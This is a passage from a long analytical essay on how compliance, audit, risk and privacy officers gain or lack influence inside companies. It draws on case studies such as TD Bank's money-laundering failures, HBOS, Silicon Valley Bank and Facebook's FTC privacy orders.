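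This is plausible, but another explanation fits the same history. The first ethics officers worked for companies that had chosen to create the job, and whose chief executives may have been unusually interested in it. Once prosecutors gave reluctant companies a reason to hire such officers too, the average officer would have had less influence even if nobody had stopped talking about values. There is also some evidence that legal expertise helps. *The Chief Compliance Officer* describes research by Rosen, Parker and Lehmann, who found that companies felt more closely watched and worried more about breaking rules when a lawyer was in charge of compliance. They also found that lawyers were worse than other professionals at building programs that prevent violations. Legal training may therefore help officers get attention more than it helps them reduce harm.

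### Pressure on internal auditors

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work. They usually have the formal access to directors that many other risk staff want, but they still face pressure to soften what they write. In *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), published by the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors, Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 heads of internal audit in North America. About 55 percent said they had been directed at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and 17 percent said it had happened three or more times. These figures cover the auditors' experience over time rather than in a single year, and they do not show how often the auditors obeyed.

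A direct line to the audit committee can even make internal auditors more cautious about raising an alarm. In *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) gave experienced internal auditors a hypothetical case and asked them to assess the risk of fraud. Those who were to report to the audit committee gave lower assessments than those who were to report to management. They saw more danger to themselves in telling directors about a serious problem, since managers who looked bad in front of the board could retaliate.

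This result runs against the purpose of the reporting line, and it is a reason for caution about proposals to create internal audit teams at AI laboratories. But the experiment measured what auditors reported, not what their companies did next. A milder warning to directors could still achieve more than a stronger one to a manager who intends to ignore it. Protecting auditors from retaliation might also remove the effect.

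### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian group and the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had a compliance department, internal auditors and directors who received their findings. It also had a great deal to lose. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, neglect its controls against money laundering and file inaccurate reports of large cash transactions. Fortune (2024) reported that the group's penalties totaled about $3.1 billion, including $1.89 billion to the Justice Department.

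TD Bank admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, so they are unusually well established, although prosecutors chose which ones to include. TD had a program that "appeared adequate on paper", with a responsible officer and written policies. Senior executives also expected every department's budget to stay the same each year, under what was called a "flat cost paradigm". The group spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while the bank's profits rose by about 26 percent.

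The bank's anti-money-laundering staff repeatedly asked for better monitoring. Its software flagged suspicious transactions for analysts to review, but excluded most checks and all domestic electronic transfers between banks. In 2012 staff proposed rules for monitoring those transfers, and an executive in the group's anti-money-laundering department rejected them. Another employee pointed out the gap in 2019 and 2020, also without success. From January 2018 to April 2024, $18.3 trillion in transactions went through the bank unmonitored.

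Executives could put the budget ahead of even a regulator's instruction. In 2015 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told TD to monitor high-risk customers more closely. Executives paused the project in 2016 for lack of resources, revived it briefly and paused it again, partly because of "cost". The bank told the regulator in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that the new rules were in development, but it never introduced them.

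Employees' moral discomfort did not stop the money laundering either. One launderer, whom employees knew as David, moved about $474 million through the bank and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. In late 2020 a branch manager begged regional managers to act, writing that the tellers no longer felt comfortable handling the transactions. David's network kept using the bank until February 2021.

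The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) gives a recommended fine for TD of $300 million to $600 million, based on a culpability score of 10 and a base fine of $150 million. The score started at 5, rose by 5 because senior staff were involved and by 2 because of earlier violations, and fell by 2 because TD cooperated. The bank itself paid $500,000, the maximum that the parties agreed applied to its offence, plus a $452 million forfeiture. Its parent company, which pleaded guilty to related offences, paid a criminal penalty of $1.43 billion.

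This threat may have had so little effect because executives didn't expect it to be carried out. Suppose the flat budget saved TD $100 million a year from 2014 through 2022, or $900 million in total. Better controls would then have been worth the money only if executives saw at least a 29 percent chance of a $3.1 billion penalty. Their experience gave them little reason to think the chance was that high. In 2013 regulators had fined the bank $37.5 million over similar failures, about 1 percent of what the group paid in 2024. The Comptroller's office criticised the bank again in 2015 and 2018, but the plea agreement lists no further money-laundering penalty before 2024.

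Detection alone is not a full explanation, because regulators and auditors already knew about some of the weaknesses. The executives seem to have given little weight to the chance that known problems would lead to severe punishment. In late 2021, for instance, the group paused a project to monitor Zelle, a mobile payment service, because it was not "an exposed risk or regulatory need". One would expect this if liability governed the decision and the perceived threat was small.

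The prosecution of another bank did not change that perception enough. In February 2018 an American bank settled with the Justice Department, partly because it had stopped testing whether its monitoring thresholds missed suspicious transactions. A senior compliance officer at TD told an internal committee that TD did such tests, but it had effectively stopped them by then. Over the next five years it tested only one of about 40 monitoring rules.

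The other likely reason is that the heads of compliance expected credit for saving money. The group's chief anti-money-laundering officer set the department's budget and priorities. In a 2019 email, this officer acknowledged a "historical underspend" on compliance, yet the American budget stayed roughly flat. Both this officer and the head of the American program boasted in their self-assessments that they had worked within the flat budget. This suggests that they thought their superiors would value cutting costs, though it does not prove that their bonuses depended on it. The staff who wanted better monitoring therefore often lost to the leaders of their own department. The chief officer regularly briefed the boards of the bank and its parent group, so a lack of access to directors cannot explain these defeats.

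The plea agreement limited the bank's control over its compliance budget. TD had to hire an independent compliance monitor for three years, and prosecutors can extend the term. The monitor reports to the Justice Department, so executives cannot quietly postpone a project and tell the authorities that it is in development. The settlement also required TD to prioritize funding and staffing the repairs, according to Monitor Daily's *TD Bank Resolves AML Investigations*. TD spent $507 million on them in fiscal 2025 and expected to spend about as much in 2026, American Banker reported.

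The monitor was one of several causes of this change. TD had begun repairs before the plea and has since appointed new compliance leaders. Regulators also capped the assets of its American banks at $434 billion, which stopped it from growing as its executives had planned. American Banker later reported that TD had shrunk its American business by $48 billion to make room under the cap. Unlike a possible future fine, the cap restricted TD's business immediately, so TD could not treat it as a remote risk.

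TD's higher spending shows that the compliance staff finally won the budget dispute, but not that the new controls catch money launderers. TD planned to audit those controls for much of 2026. No one will know whether the staff can defend their budget without outside supervision until the monitor has left.

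## 1995 to 2023: chief risk officers in banks

TD Bank's anti-money-laundering staff were trying to stop crimes. Banks also employ people to watch the lawful risks a bank takes to make money, such as lending to a property developer or betting on interest rates. Since the 1990s many large banks have put these people under a *chief risk officer*, an executive who oversees risk across the company.

A bank suffers from its own bad loans, but other people share the losses, so its chief risk officer may still need help from the law, as a product-safety office does. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, point out that deposit insurance and the expectation of a government rescue give a bank's creditors less reason to restrain it. Traders whose bonuses depend on taking risks also have little reason to hold back. The risk officer therefore has to argue with colleagues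 who would gain from a risk and bear only part of the losses.

### Banks that appointed a risk officer

Chief risk officers became popular in the United States after the scandals of the early 2000s, when new laws and regulations pressed banks to control their risks. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied what followed, using data on the derivatives holdings of 157 large banks from 1995 to 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a currency or a loan.

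Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use newer and riskier derivatives, according to a summary from the University of Toronto. These were credit derivatives, swaps and options that banks arranged privately instead of buying on an exchange. Having a chief risk officer made no such difference to banks' use of futures and forwards, which are older and simpler. This suggests that the banks with these officers did not simply want more derivatives of every kind.

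The first of Pernell and colleagues' two explanations is that the officers themselves favored the new derivatives. Risk managers had gained influence in the turbulent 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when bank leaders saw less need for them. Kim Pernell told Newswise that they then "rebranded themselves" as people who could raise profits by reducing the bank's safety margins. Personnel managers had exaggerated legal threats to gain influence, but Dobbin (2016) argues in *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* that risk officers offered to help shareholders make money and did not overstate the law.

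They aimed to maximize *risk-adjusted return*, the profit a bank earns for each unit of risk. Suppose two trades would each earn $10 million, and the bank estimates that the first could lose $50 million in a bad year and the second $100 million. As long as the bank stayed within its limits, a risk officer who wanted the best risk-adjusted return would approve the first trade and might ask for more of it, while one who only wanted to avoid losses might oppose both.

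This works only if the estimates are right, and banks had little history on which to base estimates for new derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli note that before the 2008 crisis some banks expected complex securities with the top credit rating to be as stable as corporate debt with the same rating. An officer who trusted such an estimate could approve a disastrous trade in good faith.

The second explanation is *organizational licensing*. Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" when people who have done something good feel freer to misbehave afterward. Pernell and colleagues suggest that managers of trading desks policed their own risks less once the bank had appointed somebody else to do it. If so, even a cautious officer could make a bank more reckless, unless the officer could stop more bad trades than the desk managers used to stop.

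The evidence for licensing is indirect, because data on holdings do not directly show what desk managers were thinking. Some banks may also have appointed a chief risk officer because they already planned to expand into complex derivatives, which could explain the order of events without licensing. The different result for futures and forwards does not rule this out.

Chief executives who owned a lot of their bank's stock could restrain a risk officer's appetite for derivatives, and so could institutional investors with large stakes in the bank, according to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate*, a summary of a talk by Frank Dobbin. Their own potential losses explain their caution more easily than liability or ethics does.

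### Banks that gave the officer pay and rank

Ellul and Yerramilli reached a more encouraging result by measuring how strong a bank's risk function was. They collected information on the 74 largest publicly listed American bank holding companies and combined it into an index. A bank scored higher if

- it had a designated chief risk officer
- this officer was among its five best-paid executives
- the officer's pay was high compared with the chief executive's
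- the directors who oversaw risk had worked in banking
- those directors met often.

The index is a weighted average of such measures. A statistical method sets the weights so that this single score best captures how the banks differ.

In 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored high on the index in 2006, before the crisis, had bought fewer risky mortgage-backed securities, traded fewer derivatives and had a smaller share of bad loans. Their stocks did slightly better, and option prices implied that investors expected smaller swings in those stocks.

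Ellul and Yerramilli then followed the banks from 2000 through 2008 and compared each bank with itself over time. They measured *tail risk* by how far a bank's stock fell on the market's worst 5 percent of days. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average bank and one stronger than five in six others, its tail risk the next year was 0.62 standard deviations lower and its stock's volatility was 0.6 standard deviations lower, both large effects. The published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which covers 1995 to 2010, also links a stronger risk function to lower tail risk and higher returns on assets.

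The main doubt is whether the risk officers caused the caution. A board that becomes more careful may raise the risk officer's pay and cut risky lending at the same time, and comparing a bank with itself over time does not rule this out. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by using each bank's earlier history to predict its index, and the result held. They also cite Keys and colleagues (2009), who found that mortgage lenders had fewer defaults when the risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay. That study is closer to a deployment dispute, since someone at the lender had to decide which mortgages to approve.

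Both sets of findings can be right because the researchers compared different things. Pernell and colleagues studied banks that had a chief risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli studied banks whose risk staff were highly paid and backed by experienced directors, and they defined the post so broadly that every bank in their published sample had one by 2008. Their definition included chief credit officers and chief compliance officers, whose jobs were more about refusing bad loans or preventing violations than raising returns. A bank could therefore appoint a chief risk officer, and buy more derivatives, without having a strong risk function by Ellul and Yerramilli's measure.

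Pernell thinks promotion gave risk experts more power, which they used to take more risk, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli associate power with restraint. The most likely explanation for the difference is that higher rank helps officers do whatever they and the directors want. A well-paid officer can make a bank safer if the mandate is to prevent large losses, or riskier if it is to use up the bank's risk limits.

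### Banks that the law forced to act

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. The committee had to meet at least quarterly and include an independent director as chair and at least one member with experience in risk management. The Federal Reserve also required companies with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the committee. Large banks had to comply by 2015.

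These rules helped researchers because they required banks that had not chosen to have a chief risk officer to appoint one. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, comparing those that had to change with banks of similar legal standing that already complied in 2010.

| Requirement | Banks above the threshold in 2010 and 2014 | Already complied in 2010 | Had to change |
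|---|---|---|---|
| Risk committee ($10 billion) | 52 | 38 | 14 |
| Chief risk officer ($50 billion) | 23 | 19 | 4 |

Suppose risk fell by 30 percent both at the banks that had to add a committee and at those that already had one. Something that affected both groups, such as the end of the crisis or other parts of the Act, would then probably explain the fall. If risk instead fell by 40 percent at the banks that had to add a committee and by 30 percent at the others, the committee might explain the difference.

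Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured risk mainly by the volatility of a bank's daily stock returns. Volatility fell sharply in both groups, but no further at the banks that had to add a committee. At the four banks that had to appoint an officer, volatility was higher than the comparison predicted, by 23 percent of the typical bank's level. This difference was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009, so it is weak evidence that the officers did harm.

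They also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it. A bank with $11 billion in assets is much like one with $9 billion, except that only the first had to have a committee. If committees reduced risk, risk should drop suddenly at the line, but the researchers found no significant drop. They could not run this test for risk officers because only three usable banks were near the $50 billion line.

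The results make a large benefit from the mandate unlikely, but fourteen banks, and especially four, are too few to reliably detect a modest one. The comparison also assumes that risk would have changed similarly in both groups without the law. But risk had risen more during the crisis at banks that already had a committee or an officer, so it had further to fall afterward. That could hide some benefit at the banks that had to change.

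The mandate also did not lead banks to discuss risk more. The average number of times banks used the word "risk" in their filings rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015, but the increase was not significantly larger at the banks that had to change than at the others.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have complied only symbolically, by creating the post without giving it any power. Alternatively, the banks that needed a risk committee may already have had one. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) supports this second explanation. Stulz and colleagues also found no fall in risk at banks that adopted a committee because of the Act. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk by some measures, especially if its members were experts, although their stock prices were more volatile overall.

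*Risk governance*, a study of American bank holding companies, provides some evidence on the other side. It looked at banks that adopted formal board limits on risk after regulators intervened, and linked these limits to better performance. Regulators may therefore achieve more by making directors decide how much the bank can afford to lose than by making them fill a post. But banks that adopted the limits may also have been better managed in other ways.

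### How risk staff get a hearing

Bank-level statistics cannot show what happens when a risk officer disagrees with a lending division. In *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, Mikes (2011) studied two banks in depth, under the pseudonyms Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and conducted 53 interviews with risk staff at five others. Mikes found that risk staff sought influence in two ways.

At Fraser Bank, risk staff tried to measure everything. A common tool is *economic capital*, an estimate of the annual loss that a business should exceed only rarely, such as one year in a hundred. Risk staff can put pressure on a division by raising this estimate, without disputing individual loans. Suppose a lending division earns $12 million and its economic capital is $80 million. If the bank demands a 10 percent return on that capital, the division has to earn $8 million to justify its risks, so it looks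 successful. If the risk staff raise the estimate to $130 million, the division needs $13 million and looks like a failure.

This approach gives risk staff an expertise that others cannot easily challenge, and Mikes thinks it is better at creating an independent department. But it leaves them with little to contribute when a danger is hard to measure, such as the collapse of a market that has never collapsed before, and they may not even try to join the discussion.

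At Goethebank, risk staff were more skeptical of numbers. They measured particular risks but relied on experience and imagined scenarios for larger questions about the bank's future. They kept the boundary between themselves and the business vague so that they could influence decisions as managers made them. Compliance officers have similarly found that access to everyday conversations matters more than a formal line to the board. But staff who work so closely with a division may find it harder to oppose its managers, and they have no authoritative number to point to if those managers stop listening.

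### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore lost the argument and his job as head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and the Bank of Scotland. His department checked whether HBOS followed its regulators' rules, including in how it sold loans and investments to customers.

Moore said in evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2009 that he had warned the board in 2004 that HBOS was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He also said that the minutes did not properly record his advice to slow down. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him late in 2004. The new head of risk came from sales and, according to Moore, had never been a risk manager.

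HBOS said it had reorganised the department and no longer needed Moore's post. Moore brought a claim under Britain's whistleblowing law, and the bank settled on terms that kept him from speaking publicly. HBOS also hired KPMG, its auditor, to investigate. KPMG rejected Moore's account of the dismissal, and Moore replied that KPMG was not independent because it earned fees from HBOS.

HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008. Lloyds TSB took it over, and British taxpayers put in about £20 billion. By then Crosby was deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, the country's financial regulator. He denied Moore's allegations but resigned from the regulator soon after Moore made them public.

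The evidence that HBOS would have survived if it had listened to Moore is weak. Moore's department dealt mainly with sales practices and compliance, while the largest losses came from lending to companies and property developers and from business abroad. Slower growth across the bank might still have reduced those losses. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards made a stronger case against HBOS in 2013. It found that power lay with the bank's divisions and that successive heads of risk lacked experience in risk management. It also found that they looked for promotion elsewhere in the bank, which would have given them a good reason not to antagonize any lending division they hoped to run.

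The law helped Moore only after HBOS had dismissed him. It gave him a claim worth settling, but no way to make the bank slow down. The settlement also kept the dispute from the public until after the bank had failed.

### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, had no chief risk officer for much of the year before it failed. Federal rules required its parent company to have one because of its size. In early 2022 the company began talks with its chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, about leaving, and she stepped down on April 29, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), which drew on the company's filings. Kim Olson succeeded her in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023).

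The gap came as interest rates were rising. The bank had put a large part of its deposits into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that rates rose from 0.25 percent to 1.75 percent by the second quarter of 2022. The bank expected them to fall again and removed its *hedges*, the contracts that protected it against higher rates, but rates kept rising. By the end of the year, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity had lost $15.2 billion in market value, almost as much as its $15.5 billion in capital.

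On March 8, 2023, the bank's parent company announced that the bank had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds and that it needed to raise money. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion on March 10, when regulators closed the bank. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money.

A risk officer might have objected to removing the hedges, but the bank's risk function had been weak even when somebody held the post. In a supervisory letter sent to the board on May 31, 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (2023) concluded that the bank's independent risk staff had too little authority or had failed to make good use of what they had. The board's risk committee had never met privately with the chief risk officer, and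 it relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the officer's performance. Management committees could discuss risks but not make decisions about them. Executives' pay barely reflected how well they managed risk.

The bank's management had removed Izurieta because of concerns about the officer's experience and qualifications, according to the inspector general. If those concerns were justified, replacing the officer was sensible, and the failure was leaving the post empty for so long. The bank also looked elsewhere for reassurance. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* noted that at about the time Izurieta left, the bank hired a consultant whose report judged its deposits safer.

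The Federal Reserve Board (2023) acknowledged in its review that its supervisors had not fully understood Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses and had not done enough about the ones they found. Lawyers took an interest in the chief risk officer vacancy only after the collapse, when they were preparing shareholder lawsuits, according to Insurance Journal's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023).

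### What a legally required post gives its holder

A required post can give a risk officer access to directors. Stulz and colleagues interviewed risk committee chairs, 14 of them at banks, and concluded that the committees actively monitored management. The chairs said they dealt mainly with the chief risk officer and wanted to hear about problems early. This access may be valuable, since Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had higher stock returns in 2007 and 2008.

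The law also lets the officer invoke a regulator, but answering to that regulator takes up much of the officer's time with the committee. The chairs said regulatory matters filled about half of their committees' meetings. They also reported little disagreement with management over risk policy, which could mean that risk officers settle disputes before the meeting or rarely start any.

Requiring a bank to have a chief risk officer does not ensure that the chief executive wants to hear bad news or that the officer wants to deliver it. It also gives the officer neither the right to stop a trade nor protection from losing the job after an unwelcome warning. In their letter to Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors told the board to plan private meetings with the head of risk, but Izurieta had already been out of the post for a month when the letter arrived.

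## The mid-1990s to 2026: privacy officers and the uses of uncertain law

American law has never required most companies to employ a privacy officer, but many large ones had one by the 2000s. These officers try to limit how a company collects, uses and shares personal information. When the management scholar H. Jeff Smith studied seven American companies in 1994, executives rarely asked about privacy, and the middle managers who worried about it often guessed at what to do. Smith partly blamed the vagueness of American privacy law and recommended stricter, European-style rules. Congress never passed a general privacy law, but privacy staff gained rank and budgets. Two sets of interviews give conflicting evidence about how much power they gained.

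### An enforcer that was hard to predict

*Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2011) draws on interviews with chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders. The American sample included only nine officers, according to *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020). Waldman's own research points to the opposite conclusion. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy in Europe* (2013) added officers in Germany, Spain and France, and a later book also covered Britain. Bamberger and Mulligan told the law professor Daniel Solove that they had conducted more than 100 interviews in all, some with engineers and regulators. They chose leading companies on purpose and did not expect the results to describe ordinary ones.

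The officers traced their influence partly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) describes how the agency began in the late 1990s to punish companies that broke their own privacy policies. It later pursued some practices that companies had disclosed to customers, so lawyers could no longer promise that a well-written disclaimer would keep a company out of trouble.

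By 2013, laws in 45 states required companies to tell people when a security breach had exposed their data. Lapses that a company could once have kept quiet became news, and directors started to ask about them.

Executives now needed someone to predict what regulators, customers and reporters would object to next. One privacy officer's bosses wanted a "wonderful privacy program" and left the officer to decide what that meant. The officers spent about half their time with regulators, campaigners and their counterparts at other companies, so they knew things their colleagues could not easily check. They then put trained staff into the business units. One company had 20 people working only on privacy and another 300 who handled it as part of other jobs.

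Smith had blamed vague law for neglect, while Bamberger and Mulligan say it gave experts authority. Both can be right, because in 1994 no agency was enforcing the law against companies like these.

Even later, the threat may have looked larger than it was. In the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Diamantis and Nithyanand describe the FTC as a small agency and count only four data privacy projects among the 44 consumer protection initiatives in its 2023 budget request. Privacy officers, like the personnel managers who warned of wrongful-discharge suits, may have benefited because their employers overestimated the danger.

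The interviews also offer more evidence of privacy officers' access than of disputes they won. One officer joked that a request for $500,000 to study opt-in consent would go nowhere. The clearest example of changed behavior that Bamberger and Mulligan gave Solove is Yahoo. In 2004, the company gave the Chinese government information that helped it imprison the journalist Shi Tao. After lawsuits and a hostile congressional hearing, Yahoo strengthened its privacy and human rights staff. A few years later, it fought an American surveillance demand in a secret court. Bamberger and Mulligan credit the staff because, they say, the law had not changed. But Yahoo was contesting demands under a surveillance law that Congress had passed in 2007, and resisting a government in an American court is easier than resisting one in Beijing. Public shame may also have influenced Yahoo as much as the fear of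 more lawsuits did.

### Detailed rules in Spain

Spain had a general privacy law, detailed security requirements and a regulator that imposed heavy fines, all of which Smith wanted. Yet the Spanish privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed had smaller staffs and weaker links to their boards than the Americans. Many worked in legal departments that product teams avoided. One said Spanish customers asked only for a promise to follow the rules, while German customers, whose law listed security measures in about ten short points, wanted to discuss how the security worked. Another complained that businesses thought a data center inside the European Union solved their problems, although engineers in India, Egypt, Chile and the United States could still access the data.

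The fines gave companies less reason to be careful than the size of the fines suggests. Several officers thought full compliance was impossible. One kept a "thermometer" that showed the company at 82 percent compliance and treated the remaining 18 percent as accepted risk. Another said that companies with ten million customers set money aside for fines as if they were a tax. If a company expects to be fined no matter what it does, extra care barely lowers its expected liability.

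Uncertain liability may therefore strengthen an expert more than a clear rule, because a company can meet a clear rule with a checklist. For example, if a rule requires an app to show a consent box before it records a user's location, an engineer can add the box in an afternoon, and the privacy officer then has no legal argument against recording the location every minute. If the law instead forbids unfair collection, the officer can argue that recording every minute is unfair, and the head of product cannot easily prove otherwise.

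This advantage depends on executives believing both that somebody will enforce the standard and that taking care will help them. Clear rules can also help if they protect the expert, as they did in Germany. German law was more detailed than American law, but it required many companies to appoint a data protection officer and gave that officer direct access to top management and legal protection against dismissal, which Paul Moore lacked at HBOS. Works councils, which represent employees, also pressed companies on privacy. The German officers had about as much influence as their American counterparts.

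The comparison covers few companies, and Bamberger and Mulligan say the Spanish sample is too small to generalize from. Spain's law was also newer, and its technology companies were already copying American practice.

### What Waldman saw inside technology companies

In *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman argues that privacy staff can sincerely care about privacy and still spend their days helping their employers collect data. The book draws on nearly four years of fieldwork, during which Waldman watched design meetings and read internal procedures. Paul Ohm, reviewing the book in Jotwell, counts 125 interviews, and ZDNET reports that Waldman embedded himself in three companies, which the book does not name.

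In an interview with Solove, Waldman described two companies that had reduced their privacy impact assessments to a small chart on engineers' desks. These assessments are supposed to identify how a product could harm people's privacy before the company builds it. At one of the companies, engineers were told to "just check 'no'" in every box. The privacy staff who wrote the form said they had to make things easy for engineers who did not understand privacy. Elsewhere, outside vendors sold forms that were already more than half complete.

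Waldman also spent more than a week with a privacy team at a medium-sized company. The team produced many reports and policies, nearly all about giving users clearer notices and more chances to click "agree". Its "comprehensive" review of the company's products covered only their privacy policies, consent buttons and cookie notices. When the team's members talked about why they had taken the job, they described privacy much more broadly.

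Companies could limit such staff without openly overruling them. According to Waldman, managers moved budgets away from privacy, set the agenda and kept privacy staff apart from designers. Ohm describes an "access trap", in which staff let many problems pass so that colleagues will keep inviting them to meetings. This trap resembles the self-censorship that AI ethics staff described to Ahlawat and colleagues.

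Waldman disputes the benefits of vague law. Following Edelman's work on discrimination, Waldman argues that unclear privacy rules let a company's staff define its duties narrowly, while clear ones mostly require procedures that software can document. Impact assessments were meant to find risks to users, but the privacy staff Waldman met described them as a way to find risks of lawsuits or investigations. This difference matters most when a design is harmful but unlikely to bring a lawsuit.

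### Officers and engineers

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers mostly asked different people. A chief privacy officer knows who attends board meetings and what the company's policy requires, while an engineer knows whether anybody mentioned that policy when the team was designing the product. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman 2018) draws on interviews with 40 technologists and lawyers. Many of the engineers equated privacy with encryption or with giving users notice, and few remembered ever meeting a privacy specialist one-on-one to discuss their work, even though a privacy officer at the same company could have had direct access to the chief executive.

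The two studies also covered different kinds of companies. Bamberger and Mulligan's officers worked at large firms in many industries, and one of them praised the programs at Microsoft and Procter & Gamble as excellent. A soap maker like Procter & Gamble gives up little by collecting less data, so its privacy officer can win more easily. Waldman studied technology companies, including start-ups, where revenue often depends on data. One start-up executive told Waldman that data meant better targeting and more investment. In the arithmetic of caution, C was much higher at those companies.

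Timing may explain some of the rest. Bamberger and Mulligan did their first interviews from 2008 to 2012, before Europe's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. That law allows fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue, but it also requires records and impact assessments, which companies can easily reduce to filling in forms.

Bamberger and Mulligan therefore provide better evidence of how privacy officers gained rank, while Waldman provides better evidence of how little that rank could affect a product that relied on collecting a lot of data. Neither counted how many launches privacy staff delayed or changed. Both found evidence that favors liability. Some of the officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's study had their jobs because of FTC cases against their employers, and Waldman found that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at making privacy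 part of design.

### Facebook's first order

Facebook is a hard test of that finding, because it depends on personal data and has been under FTC orders since 2012. The FTC had accused it of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook paid no fine, but it had to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and run a "comprehensive privacy program" with a named employee in charge. An outside assessor would check the program every two years for 20 years. Future violations could bring fines of up to $16,000 each, a large threat to a company with about a billion users.

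If vague duties were enough to give privacy experts power, the order should have strengthened Facebook's, because it left the company to work out what a reasonable program was. Sandy Parakilas, who policed outside developers' use of Facebook data in 2011 and 2012, told *The Guardian* in 2018 that he had warned senior executives that the company could not see what happened to data once developers had it. Parakilas proposed auditing the developers and recalled one executive replying, "Do you really want to see what you'll find?"

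A personality-quiz app later passed data on up to 87 million people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Most of them had never used the app, but their friends had. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015. Its assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, nevertheless reported that the privacy controls were working effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. PricewaterhouseCoopers had relied heavily on what Facebook's managers told it. Because nobody independent was testing the results, complying with an open-ended duty had become a matter of producing paperwork.

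### The $5 billion penalty and the second order

In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the first order. Among other things, the agency accused Facebook of deciding whether to enforce its rules against developers based on whether it profited from them. The penalty was a record for the agency and equaled about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue. But the company's share price had risen when the amount leaked, which suggests that investors had feared something worse.

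The second order, which a federal court approved in April 2020, is much more specific. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and document its decisions. A committee of independent directors oversees the privacy program, and only that committee can remove the compliance officers in charge of it. Those officers and Mark Zuckerberg must separately certify every quarter that the program complies with the order, and a false certification can bring civil or criminal penalties. The assessor may no longer rely mainly on management's statements.

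This protected privacy staff from dismissal, gave them a role in every launch and meant the chief executive had something personal to lose. The staff still had no veto. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that Facebook could still decide for itself how much privacy was appropriate as long as it wrote down its reasoning.

Personal liability may have shaped Facebook's settlement with the FTC. Shareholders sued the company's directors and officers in Delaware, alleging among other things that Facebook had overpaid the FTC to keep Zuckerberg from being named in the case. The defendants denied wrongdoing and settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of trial. That settlement doesn't prove the allegation, but if it is true, Facebook put protecting one executive ahead of saving billions of dollars.

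The order led Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, to spend more than $8 billion on privacy between 2019 and January 2025, by the company's own account. It had more difficulty establishing control over its data. In 2021 privacy engineers in its advertising business warned colleagues that they could not confidently promise regulators that the company would not use certain data for a certain purpose. They cited a wave of new privacy laws to argue for years of investment in rebuilding the systems. After *Vice* published their document in 2022, Meta said the document did not describe all of its controls.

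In May 2023 the FTC said that the independent assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy program. It proposed to stop Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the program complied with the order. That would have given an outsider something close to a veto over new products. The proposal also covered data about users under 18. Meta called it a "political stunt" and challenged the agency's authority in court, but judges declined in 2023 and 2024 to block the proceeding.

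Staff could also use the order against their employer. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025. Baig alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data, that this could violate the order, and that managers retaliated after Baig repeatedly warned them. Meta disputed the claims and said it dismissed Baig for poor performance. The order gave Baig a legal argument, but by Baig's account that argument did not persuade the managers.

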